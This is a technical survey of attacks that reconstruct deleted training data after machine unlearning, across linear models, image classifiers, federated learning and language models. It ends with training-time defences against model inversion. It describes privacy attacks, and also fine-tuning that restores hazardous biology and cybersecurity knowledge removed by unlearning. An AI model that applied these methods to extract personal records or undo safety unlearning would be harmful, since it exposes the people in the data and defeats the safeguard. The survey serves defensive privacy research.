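Bertran and colleagues first tested how much a single linear model leaks by running a strong membership inference attack on linear models trained on US income data. The attack did little better than guessing. By that test, the people in the data faced little privacy risk before anyone requested a deletion.

The reconstruction experiments used 2018 income records from New York, California and Texas, and three collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. Half of each dataset was private and half public. Each private record was deleted in turn, the model was fully retrained, and an attempt was made to reconstruct the record. This set-up favours the attacker, who has as many public records as there are private ones, all drawn from the same source.

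Two simpler guesses served as baselines. One was the average of all public records. The other, called MaxDiff, was the public record whose prediction changed most between the two models.

Bertran and colleagues measured the reconstructions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. They present the results as curves and give no overall success rates. For ridge regression on the income data, the reconstructions were almost perfect in all three states, with or without an added embedding. For logistic regression and support vector machines, two kinds of linear classifier, errors in the approximation made the results less exact, but many reconstructions were still very close. The attack beat both baselines in nearly every test. The exception was the support vector machine with an embedding, where MaxDiff did about as well.

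On images, the attack beat both baselines for all three datasets and all three types of model. Its advantage was clearest on CIFAR-10, where the measure used, cosine similarity, is also most informative. Pictures of digits are mostly black background, so two different digits can score as similar. If pixels are coded as −1 or 1 and two pictures agree on 85% of them, their cosine similarity is 0.7. A reconstructed income record can also score high despite an important error, because one with nine of ten categorical fields right scores 0.9 even if the wrong field is the sensitive one.

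A model that predicts poorly can still reveal a deleted record, because the attack relies on how the parameters changed when the record was deleted. The attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers had accuracies of only 39.5% to 50.4%, and the attacked income regressions explained only 28% to 35% of the variation in income.

The provider retrained fully each time, so these results do not depend on imperfect unlearning. Approximate unlearning can expose more. In a test on language models, *TRACE* (2026) reports exact reconstruction of 51% of deleted samples after an approximate method, compared with 5% after retraining.

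### Exposing people who stay

A deletion can also reveal records that remain. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a median. Suppose five people earn €30,000, €40,000, €50,000, €60,000 and €70,000, and a service publishes the median, €50,000. When the highest earner's record is deleted, the service publishes the lower of the two middle values, €40,000, which is the exact salary of someone who did not request a deletion.

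Publishing an exact median protects people's privacy poorly, so Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about a task that a service could perform once with strong privacy. For example, a service might hold a secret list of patients' ID numbers and count how many different numbers appear in its data a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one entry changes this total by at most one, so a little noise would protect every patient in a single release.

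An attacker can defeat this protection by planting copies of every possible number, in multiples of three, and then requesting deletions. The attacker chooses a group of numbers and deletes two copies of each. A number in the group now adds to the total only if it is also on the secret list, so the new total shows roughly how many of the group belong to patients. Deleting a third copy of each resets the counts for the next group. With enough groups, the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire list, unless the noise is large.

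This version requires very many planted records. A stronger version of the proof needs only a few, and applies to any algorithm that performs the task and matches perfect retraining after each deletion. But the task is artificial, and the effect on ordinary models may be much smaller. When Chen and colleagues deleted one record from models trained on Insta-NY and attacked the remaining records, the AUC was higher than for the old model alone but still below 0.6.

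## Recovering deleted data from deep networks and federated systems

The attack on linear classifiers requires an estimate of the Hessian matrix. For a network with a million parameters, this matrix has a trillion entries, far too many to estimate from public data. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues leave the Hessian out. They treat the change in the parameters as an approximation of the deleted record's gradient and search for an input that would produce that gradient. They call this unlearning inversion.

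### From a change in parameters to an image

Suppose a company trains an image classifier and uploads it to a cloud service that hosts it for users. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the company unlearns it and uploads the new version. The attacker is the cloud operator, who runs the model as agreed but keeps the parameters of both versions. The operator doesn't know how the company unlearned the record or what the training data looked like.

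The operator begins by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones:

*d* = *θ*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *θ*ₒₗ𝒹

Training moved the parameters against the record's gradient, so undoing that step should make *d* point in roughly the gradient's direction. (Hu and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, but their own rule for unlearning gives this order, which *UnlearnShield* (2026) also uses.)

The operator then takes a dummy image *x*′, computes the gradient *g*(*x*′) that it would have in the old model, and adjusts its pixels to minimise

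−cos(*g*(*x*′), *d*) + *α* TV(*x*′)

The first term uses cosine similarity because the operator doesn't know the learning rate, so only the direction of *d* is informative. TV, or total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and penalising it discourages noise.

Unlearning inversion looks for an image that would have changed the model in the observed way, so it can lead to an individual photograph, whereas class inversion looks for any image that the model confidently recognises. Hu and colleagues assume that the operator knows the deleted image's label. Without it, an attacker can often read the label from the gradient or try each label in turn. Treating the label as another unknown also gave similar results in a test with eight deleted images.

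### How much the unlearning method gives away

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. Hu and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the training images, which stood for public data, and then fine-tuned it for one pass on the remaining 20%, which stood for the company's private data. They deleted one private image in two ways. For exact unlearning, they went back to the network trained on public data and fine-tuned it again without the image. For approximate unlearning, they edited the parameters directly:

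*θ*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *θ*ₒₗ𝒹 + (*ηm*/*b*) × gradient of the deleted image

Here *η* is the learning rate (0.001), *m* the number of passes (1) and *b* the batch size (128). The change in the parameters is therefore the deleted image's gradient divided by 128,000, and dividing by a constant doesn't affect cosine similarity. This makes the unlearning method close to the best case for the attack. The only mismatch is that the company computes the gradient before fine-tuning, while the attacker computes it afterwards.

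After approximate unlearning, the attack recovered images with recognisable objects, though some had large pixel errors. After exact unlearning, it recovered nothing clear except when the private dataset had only 4, 8 or 16 images, in which case some reconstructions showed a recognisable deer or the outline of a cat. For one set of eight images, the average perceptual distance between the reconstructions and the originals was 0.339 after exact unlearning and 0.319 after approximate unlearning (lower is closer), so the two methods leaked about equally by this measure.

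Hu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of exact unlearning to randomness in retraining. That can't be the whole explanation for the tiny datasets. Eight images fit into one batch, so a pass is a single step and their order makes no difference. If the loss is an average over the batch, as is usual, the change in the parameters works out as

*d* = (*η*/8) × (gradient of the deleted image − average gradient of the other seven)

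The attacker then tries to match a mixture. One pass over the 10,000 private CIFAR-10 images takes about 79 steps, and their random order adds further differences.

Hu and colleagues also report faithful reconstructions of chest X-rays and of loan applicants' records with 24 fields each. The attack worked less well when they fine-tuned for two or three passes instead of one, especially against exact unlearning. It also worked less well when the company deleted several images together, which mixes their gradients. From a deletion of 128 images, they selected five readable reconstructions to show, one of which includes a cat's eye.

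### Inferring only the label

An ordinary user of the cloud service can see the model's confidence scores but not its parameters. Hu and colleagues describe a separate attack that such a user could carry out, which reveals only the class of the deleted images.

While the old model is still online, the user prepares ten probes for each class. A probe starts as random noise, and the user adjusts it through repeated queries until the old model assigns it to the chosen class with a confidence of at least 0.999. After the deletion, the user sends the same probes to the new model and computes, for each class,

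drop = average of (old confidence − new confidence)

The user picks the class with the largest drop in confidence, since a model trained on fewer examples of a class should predict it less confidently. The probes look like noise to a person, but they only need to reveal that change.

The test used 512 private images from STL-10, or about 50 per class. Hu and colleagues deleted part or all of one class and repeated this for each of the ten classes. The table shows how many of the ten classes the attack identified.

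| Share of the class deleted | Approximate unlearning, 10 probes | Approximate unlearning, 5 probes | Exact unlearning, 10 probes | Exact unlearning, 5 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Random guessing would identify the right class one time in ten, so the attack worked well except when the company retrained after deleting only about five images. In that case it mostly gave the same answer regardless of which class had lost images. With five probes, it named class 4 in eight of the ten trials. When Hu and colleagues deleted samples from three classes together, the attack identified two of them, and when they deleted samples from five, it identified four.

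When a whole class has been deleted, an attacker may not need the old model. Zheng and colleagues could usually identify the missing class from the new model's parameters alone. Comparing the old and new models helps most when part of the class remains.

### An independent test, and a blank picture

Researchers tend to test their own attacks under conditions that favour those attacks. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, ran several attacks under the same conditions. Although the title refers to language models, the benchmark includes an experiment on images, in which the provider retrained a small convolutional network after each deletion. The table gives the mean squared error between the reconstructed and deleted images, so a lower value means a closer reconstruction.

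| Attack | What the attacker used | Chest X-rays | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Old model's parameters | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| Unlearning inversion | Both models' parameters | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| Attack adapted from language models | Both models' parameters | 0.030 | 0.141 | 0.109 |
| Baseline | Old model's scores | 0.191 | 0.248 | 0.264 |
| TAPE | Both models' scores, plus an auxiliary dataset | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.017 |

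Unlearning inversion cut the error by more than two thirds on all three collections. Qian and colleagues conclude that comparing the models reveals significant information about the deleted images. However, the baselines are weak because they search for an image that lowers the old model's prediction loss, which tends to produce noise on a deep network.

A uniform grey image would be a more demanding baseline. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, those in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a grey image of average brightness would have a mean squared error of about 0.06, about the same as unlearning inversion's 0.062. The two are also close on the benchmark's other measure, cosine similarity, where the attack scored 0.892 and the grey image would score roughly 0.9. These scores therefore don't show that the attack recovered recognisable images from CIFAR-10. A failure to do so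 would also fit Hu and colleagues' finding that retraining usually defeats the attack.

TAPE's error of 0.017 on CIFAR-10 is much harder to dismiss. Surprisingly, TAPE had access only to scores but beat attacks that had the parameters. It also had an auxiliary dataset, which those attacks lacked, so the comparison suggests that knowing what the data look like can help an attacker more than having the parameters. It doesn't show that scores leak more than parameters. The paper's main text doesn't state how many images the provider deleted at a time, so it is unclear how far any of these results apply to larger deletions.

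### Why federated learning gives the server an advantage

Federated learning lets hospitals that can't pool their X-ray images train a shared model to read them. A central server sends the current model to the hospitals, which are called clients. Each client trains it on its own images and sends back the new parameters. The server averages these into a new shared model and starts another round. This common procedure is called federated averaging.

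The images stay in the hospital, but the server receives each client's parameters separately and has the model the client started from, so it can subtract one from the other in every round. Researchers had used such differences to reconstruct clients' images well before anyone applied the idea to unlearning.

Federated unlearning can make it easier for the server to recover a client's data. In ordinary training, one update reflects many of a client's images. But when a client unlearns a single image, such as a patient's X-ray, by raising the loss on it, the update may depend on that image alone.

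### FUIA: keeping every update

*Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) describes a server operator who follows the protocol but keeps every update from training and unlearning. The paper's attack, FUIA, has versions for sample, client and class unlearning.

If the operator compares the shared model before and after the deletion, the difference also includes changes from the other clients. In Zhou and Zhu's analysis, the ratio of this noise to the deleted data's signal is proportional to (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the deleted share of the client's data. This factor is 7 when one image in 8 is deleted and 255 when one in 256 is deleted.

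To reduce the noise, the operator uses the stored updates from the client that requested deletion. Each update gets a weight equal to its share of the total size of all clients' updates in that round. If the client's update has size 2 and all the updates together have size 10, its weight is 0.2. The operator adds up the weighted updates from training, does the same for the unlearning period, and subtracts one sum from the other. The operator then searches for a dummy image in the same way as in unlearning inversion. Zhou and Zhu call the separated gradients "clean", although every update started from a shared model that other clients had helped to train.

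The experiments were very small, with ten clients holding eight images each, and each client that asked for a deletion removed one image. FUIA reconstructed relatively clear images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and did noticeably better than an attack that used only the difference between the shared models. It worked better against approximate unlearning than against retraining.

With 256 images per client, the reconstructions remained fairly clear after approximate unlearning, but of the four that Zhou and Zhu show after retraining, only one was clear. Deleting two images from a client made the reconstructions less distinct, and deleting four made some images unrecoverable. FUIA also did better when clients sent the gradient of a single step than when they trained for several passes before replying, because the operator did not have to estimate the gradient.

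The results for deleting a whole client are weaker evidence about unlearning, because most of the information the operator used was available before anyone requested a deletion. FUIA's search gave 90% of its weight to the client's training updates and 10% to the change in the shared model after deletion, though Zhou and Zhu found that including this change helped. In the main test, each client had only one image, so every update it sent came from training on that image. With eight images per client, the attack produced only a partial, blurred reconstruction.

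The operator can identify a deleted class by comparing the final layer before and after unlearning and picking the class whose weights and bias changed most. This does not recover an image. On CIFAR-10, the method identified every deleted class when there were up to three. With four, it found them all in 80% of trials and three of them in the rest.

### DRAUN: reproducing the client's update

FUIA relies on a long record of updates, whereas *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs deleted images from the unlearning update itself. It again assumes a server operator who follows the protocol. The operator has the shared model, the client's new parameters and the number of deleted images, and knows or can infer the images' labels, but does not know which unlearning method the client used.

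That last gap matters because many methods do two things in one step. They raise the loss on the deleted image, and lower it on images that the client keeps so that the model remains useful. The update then points in the direction

gradient of the deleted image − gradient of the retained images

Unlearning inversion searches for a single image whose gradient matches this whole mixture. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the deleted image's gradient is (1, 0) and the retained images' gradient is (0, 1). The update then points towards (1, −1). The deleted image's gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with that direction, so any wrong image whose gradient points closer to that direction will score higher in the search.

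Lamri and colleagues state as a theorem that when retained data affect the update, the deleted image isn't even a local minimum of the search. Their printed proof has a gap. It assumes that whenever the gradients don't match, changing the pixels would reduce the error, but there are some mismatches that no small change in the pixels can affect. The theorem is better read as a description of what normally happens, which the experiments support.

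DRAUN handles the mixture by simulating it. The operator creates two sets of random dummy images, one for the deleted images and one for the retained images, and makes sure they start well apart, because the gradients of identical sets would cancel. The operator then simulates the client's update twice, once using only the dummy deleted images and once using both sets, keeps whichever result is closer to the real update, and adjusts both sets slightly to bring it closer still. After 6,000 to 24,000 repetitions, the dummy deleted images are the reconstruction. The dummy retained images only account for the rest of the update.

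The experiments simulated 100 clients and compared DRAUN with unlearning inversion on ten random images from each collection. The table gives the average structural similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the client's unlearning method does | Unlearning inversion, CIFAR-10 | DRAUN, CIFAR-10 | Unlearning inversion, CIFAR-100 | DRAUN, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the loss on the deleted image | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.878 |
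| The same, with a penalty for moving far from the old model | 0.849 | 0.837 | 0.788 | 0.880 |
| Raises the loss on the deleted image and lowers it on retained images | 0.004 | 0.641 | 0.001 | 0.648 |
| The same, with adjustable weights and a further penalty | −0.006 | 0.611 | −0.007 | 0.734 |

The older attack failed completely against the two methods that use retained images, while DRAUN produced recognisable results. Against the other two methods, the older attack worked well and did slightly better than DRAUN on most of the four collections. The older attack is therefore hindered by updates that mix in retained data, and federation alone does not protect deleted data. A provider that trains its model centrally can also mix retained data into its edits, and *WARP* (2025) describes an attack on such edits. The attack filters out the parts of the model's change that resemble gradients still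 present after unlearning, then reconstructs the image from the rest.

DRAUN has the usual weaknesses of gradient inversion. Its reconstructions of handwritten characters stayed accurate when the client deleted up to four at once, but those of CIFAR-100 photographs grew noisy, and quality kept falling as the number rose to 128. The images also got worse when the client ran more local steps before replying, or when the deeper ResNet-18 replaced the small convolutional network. The 2026 AISTATS conference version, also called *DRAUN*, extends the tests to five datasets and five network designs.

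### Who has both models

*Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calls access to both the old and new models a strong assumption. This is usually true for an outsider, but a company that hosts the model, an engineer with access to backups, or the server in a federated system routinely has access to both.

In a federated system, other participants may also be able to recover deleted data, since they receive successive versions of the shared model. *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a client that reconstructs data another client has deleted, then uses the reconstruction to stop the shared model from forgetting the data or to make the model perform badly on them. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) finds that gradient differences still allow reconstruction even when clients must prove that they have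 unlearned the data, for example when banks remove old transactions from a fraud detector at an auditor's request.

A user with only query access could try to copy both models through model theft and subtract the copies. Hu and colleagues suggest this but doubt that it would work well, because errors in the copies would distort the difference. That difference is already small, since the edit in their approximate unlearning is about as large as one image's share of one training step. If the company takes one more ordinary step before releasing the model, that step adds the shares of 128 other images to the difference.

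Retraining from new random weights should hide the deleted record even better, because the parameters would differ throughout the network for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Hu and colleagues' exact unlearning was easier to attack because both models started from the same pretrained network. Many organisations work this way too. A clinic that fine-tunes a public model on a few dozen scans, then repeats the process without one of them, comes fairly close to the conditions in which the attack on exact unlearning succeeded.

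When a developer publishes the weights of successive versions of a model, anyone who downloaded both can compare them. Most such pairs would still make poor targets, because the developer has trained the new version on a great deal of other data or changed its design, in which case an attacker may not be able to subtract one set of parameters from the other. A minor release that only removes a few records is more dangerous. A publisher would produce such releases by answering each deletion request promptly with an edit that takes little compute.

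Even then, publishing the model might undo the edit. Developers often release weights in 16-bit formats, which keep only two to four significant digits, and rounding could erase changes as small as those in Hu and colleagues' experiment. If it did, the attacker would find no difference to analyse, but the published model wouldn't have unlearned anything either.

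## Forgotten data in language and image generators

Unlike a classifier, a language model produces the same kind of thing that it was trained on, namely text. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An attacker who wants a memorised letter can therefore type its opening words and let the model continue, which is training-data extraction. (OWASP also has a separate list of risks for applications built on language models.)

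After unlearning, an attacker might recover the deleted text, learn which questions the provider wanted the model to stop answering, or use further training to restore the model's ability to answer them. People describe all three as recovering forgotten data, but they require different access and expose different things.

### Searching for an input

The closest equivalent to inverting a classifier is to choose an output and search for an input that produces it. In a soft token attack, someone with the model's parameters adds a few "soft tokens" to a prompt. These are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any word. The attacker adjusts them by gradient descent until the model produces the chosen text. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a successful attack does not indicate that the text is still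 in an unlearned model, although some researchers had interpreted it that way.

They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A version of Llama 2 that had never seen TOFU needed 3.07 soft tokens on average to produce the answers. A version trained on TOFU needed 2.95, and versions that had unlearned part of it by seven methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single soft token could even make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400.

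This is possible because the soft token itself can hold the text. In the models tested, each soft token has 4,096 numbers, more than enough to store 150 characters. The attacker must also know the text beforehand to fit the soft tokens to it, so the attack recovers nothing new.

"Inversion" has a similar meaning in research on image generators. To stop a text-to-image model from producing a certain style or kind of content, a developer can edit the model to erase that concept. Testers then search for an input embedding, or for the random noise from which generation starts, that brings the concept back. *TINA* (2026) describes a search that regenerates erased concepts without any text prompt. Testers can also compute the noise that would lead to an existing picture, although *M-ErasureBench* (2025) notes that this noise already contains information about the concept. These methods can show,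 for example, that a model can still imitate a particular painter. They recover a concept rather than a training record, because any picture in the painter's style counts as a success, whether or not it resembles a training image.

### Recovering deleted text

Two-model attacks also work on language models, even when the provider has retrained. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can get token probabilities from both models, or who saved the old model's probabilities before the deletion. The attacker knows how each deleted text begins, perhaps with a patient's name and date of birth, and wants to recover the rest.

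The attack treats the old model as the retrained model moved part of the way towards the deleted texts. For a possible next token, let *p*₁ be the old model's probability, *p*₂ the new model's, and *q* the token's probability in the deleted texts. Wu and colleagues assume that, up to a constant,

log *p*₁ = (1 − *λ*) log *p*₂ + *λ* log *q*

where *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger if the old model trained longer on the deleted texts. Solving for *q* gives

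log *q* = log *p*₂ + *w*(log *p*₁ − log *p*₂)

with *w* = 1/*λ*. At each step, the attacker picks the token with the highest *q*.

Suppose the next word in a patient's record is a diagnosis. The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.40 and "bronchitis" 0.35, while the new model gives them 0.50 and 0.10. Using the old model alone, the attacker would choose "asthma". With *w* = 2, *q* is proportional to *p*₁²/*p*₂, which is 0.32 for "asthma" and about 1.2 for "bronchitis". The attacker therefore chooses "bronchitis", because the deletion made it much less likely.

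The formula can also give absurd words high scores. If the old model gave "banana" a probability of one in a million and the new model one in ten trillion, its score would be 10, the highest of the three. The attacker therefore ignores any token whose probability in the old model is less than a hundred-thousandth of the top token's. The cut-off here is four in a million, which excludes "banana".

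Wu and colleagues tested the attack on two fairly small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned each one on news articles, TOFU or biology papers, then started again from the same public model and fine-tuned it with a tenth of the data removed. The attacker received the first half of each deleted sentence or, for TOFU, the question. The table shows how often the attacker recovered every word of the rest in the right order.

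| Data and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The attacker recovered almost nothing from the new model alone, as expected after retraining. The fair baseline for this attack is the old model alone, since anyone who can compare the two models already has access to it. Comparing them more than doubled the recovery rate for Phi-1.5 on news and biology. The gains for Llama 2 were smaller, and at least two thirds of what the attacker recovered from it was available before the deletion. The gain also shrank when the old model trained for longer, presumably because it could then reproduce more of the texts on its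 own.

These figures may slightly overstate how well the attack works. Wu and colleagues found the best *w*, about 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama 2, by measuring how much deleted text each value recovered. An attacker who didn't have the deleted texts would have to guess *w*.

The team also created 1,000 artificial patient records and deleted 100 of them. An attacker who knew a patient's name, date of birth and visit date recovered 14% of the deleted records in full using the old model alone and 21% using both models. The team trained the model for eleven passes so that it would learn such long records, compared with two or three passes in the main tests.

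This attack worked better after retraining than after approximate unlearning. For Phi-1.5 on TOFU, using both the old and new models raised recovery from 7.0% to 12.0% after retraining, but only to between 7.3% and 9.0% after six approximate methods. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the general damage those methods did to the model, which meant that much of the difference between the old and new models reflected the damage rather than the deleted texts.

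*TRACE* found the opposite, with far more exact reconstructions after approximate unlearning than after retraining. Its attacker has the parameters of the models from before and after unlearning but doesn't know how any deleted text begins. The attacker first compares the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. Editing a model to forget a few texts changes mainly the embeddings of the tokens in the texts used for the edit, so the comparison gives a short list of likely words. The attacker then builds sentences from these words, one token at a time, and keeps those that are likely under the old model but unlikely under the new one.

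When eight texts were deleted at a time, this attack recovered 61% to 96% of them exactly, depending on the model, the data and the approximate unlearning method. Ranking the candidate sentences with the old model alone recovered at most 48%. In one test, exact recovery fell from 76% to 55% when the attacker had only token probabilities and so had no short list of words. Retraining also makes the short list much less useful, because it changes the embeddings of almost every word in the retained data.

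Wu and colleagues' attack therefore works best when the new model still writes well, while *TRACE* works best when the provider has made a narrow edit.

### Finding out what the provider wanted forgotten

Some unlearning methods train a language model to refuse certain questions. The refusals may hide the answers but reveal which questions the provider was worried about. For example, a clinical assistant might answer most questions about a patient but refuse any about HIV treatment, which could reveal almost as much as an answer.

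*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) uses such refusals to recover the forgotten questions. The attacker sees only the text that the unlearned model returns, and has no access to its probabilities, its parameters or the model from before unlearning. The attacker also has a collection of retained prompts, which are questions that the provider did not unlearn. The attack assumes that these prompts mention the same person or company as the forgotten questions, because providers usually remove only some of the information about someone.

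The attack, Targeted Active Search (TAS), first collects the names in the retained prompts and turns the questions into templates, such as "Where was ___ born?" The attacker then puts names into the templates, sends the questions to the model and scores how closely each reply resembles a refusal. A refusal increases the suspicion that the model was made to forget the name, and an ordinary answer reduces it. The attacker gives less weight to templates that draw refusals for many different names.

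The attacker uses up to a fifth of the available queries to try a wide range of names. An adaptive search uses most of the rest, concentrating on the most suspicious names but occasionally trying names it knows little about. The attacker uses the last tenth to test the leading names equally often on the same templates. After choosing a name, the attacker finally puts it into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

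Au and colleagues tested TAS on three datasets, using all nine combinations of three models and three unlearning methods for each. The provider had unlearned information about one randomly chosen name in DUSK and TOFU, and about one pair of names in PISTOL, whose questions concern relations between two parties. The table gives the average recall, which is the share of forgotten questions that each search recovered.

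| Search | DUSK | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS | 86.1% | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Upper confidence bound | 81.5% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| Every combination | 86.1% | 84.3% | Not feasible |
| Random | 73.1% | 28.5% | 17.5% |
| Greedy | 34.3% | 25.7% | 19.0% |

The greedy search keeps querying whichever name has drawn the strongest refusal so far. The upper confidence bound search, the strongest practical baseline, favours names with high average scores but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. TAS recovered 5 to 15 percentage points more than this search with the same number of queries. On TOFU, TAS used 5,000 queries out of about 804,000 possible combinations.

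TAS also identified the right name or pair in every run. On PISTOL, trying every combination sometimes failed to find the right pair, because unlearning one pair made the model refuse questions about related pairs too. The final round of equal testing helped TAS tell the real target from its neighbours.

However, high recall is easy to achieve once the attacker has the right name, because putting that name into every template would miss few of the forgotten questions, even without another query. Precision, the share of TAS's proposed questions that were in the forget set, is therefore more informative. It was 68% on DUSK, 66% on PISTOL and 58% on TOFU, so about a third or more of the proposed questions were wrong. Another language model judged the matches and accepted any question on the same topic, so a recovered question may not have the original wording. The attacker also chose from only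 71 names on DUSK, 24 on PISTOL and 223 on TOFU, and the right name was always on the list.

Even so, the results show that a model can stop giving an answer and still reveal that the provider removed it. After one method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), the model's replies on PISTOL had no words in common with the forgotten answers, but Au and colleagues still recovered 96% of the questions. A developer who tested only for the answers would have judged the unlearning a complete success.

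TAS fits the definition of model inversion quite well, because it works backwards from outputs to inputs that were in the training data. But it detects the effects of unlearning rather than a trace of the original training, much as an attacker can identify a deleted class from a failed inversion. Retraining gave no protection against that attack, but it probably would against TAS, because a model retrained without the forget set would not have been specially trained to refuse those questions. Au and colleagues did not test such a model.

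### Restoring an ability by further training

An attacker who has an unlearned model's parameters can also train the model further to see whether the forgotten answers return, which is called relearning. This can work even when the new training data don't contain the answers, which researchers call benign relearning. Anyone who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose might therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

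Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated what causes this. They started with a Llama 2 model trained on all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of questions and answers, and tested whether it would again give a forgotten author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One set covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their genres and awards. The other contained questions asking for full names in the same form as the test, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

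Fine-tuning on questions about other authors restored far more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors, even though only the second set of questions contained those names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a few updates on the questions about other authors brought names back, while fine-tuning on the questions about the forgotten authors brought back none.

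Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and affected the names much less. Further training on the same wording restored the sentence, and the name with it. Earlier work attributed relearning to shared topics, but gave the on-topic data more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues used equal numbers of steps, pseudo-Latin filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages describing him did.

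They also fine-tuned a retrained reference model on the same two sets of questions. It produced none of the names at any of the five points tested, up to 47 training steps. The fine-tuning data therefore did not supply the answers, so the names that the unlearned models produced must have survived the unlearning. This comparison, which many experiments on classifiers lack, makes benign relearning good evidence of incomplete removal.

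It is not inversion, though, because the attacker changes the model instead of searching for an input. After fine-tuning, the model can answer certain questions again. To get a name, the attacker has to ask a question that already gives the author's birthplace and date of birth, so the last step is ordinary extraction. An attacker who didn't know what to ask could in principle use TAS to find the questions first. Qian and colleagues' benchmark similarly lists fine-tuning attacks under "knowledge leakage" and not data reconstruction.

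Comparison with a retrained model matters even more when the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set, since any model can learn from those texts. In such a test, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models unlearned by three common methods regained the answers rapidly, while the retrained model resisted best. Only this difference in speed suggests that the unlearned models had kept some of the knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used a random tenth of the forget set, and the retrained model remained poor at reproducing the forgotten answers throughout. With so little data, a large recovery in an unlearned model is much harder to explain as new learning.

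*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. After modest fine-tuning, models unlearned with two versions of the RMU method regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities, so a failure to relearn does not necessarily mean that a model has forgotten.

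## Which defences limit the recovery of deleted data

A provider can make a single model harder to invert by changing how it trains the model or what the service returns. Stopping an attacker who compares the models from before and after a deletion requires other measures, such as disguising the update, releasing fewer versions, or training the original model under a guarantee that also covers the updated one.

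### Training a model to resist inversion

Inversion exploits the link between a model's output and its input, so several defences try to weaken that link during training. MID, from *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020), adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the amount of information a prediction contains about the input. BiDO, from *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (2022), applies a similar penalty inside the network. It minimises

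loss + *λ*ₓ[*d*(*X*, *Z*₁) + … + *d*(*X*, *Z*ₘ)] − *λ*ᵧ[*d*(*Z*₁, *Y*) + … + *d*(*Z*ₘ, *Y*)]

where *X* is the input, *Y* the label, *Z*₁ to *Z*ₘ the outputs of the hidden layers, and *d* a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The *λ*ₓ term discourages the layers from carrying details of the photograph, while the *λ*ᵧ term preserves what the network needs to recognise the person.

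Smith and colleagues attacked models trained with nine defences, using the standard Plug & Play attack and then their own versions of it with larger steps and a different loss. The table gives results for eight of the defences on FaceScrub. The last column shows the most successful of the three attacks.

| Defence | What it does in training | Test accuracy | Standard attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
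| None | | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | Penalises hidden layers that depend on the input | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | Plants a decoy for the attacker's search to find | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MIDRE | Erases random parts of the training images | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| NegLS | Puts slightly negative weights on the wrong classes | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| RoLSS | Removes some shortcut connections between layers | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
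| MID | Penalises information about the input in the output | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | Trains only part of a pretrained network on private data | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| AT-AT | Rewards reliance on patterns that people can't see | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

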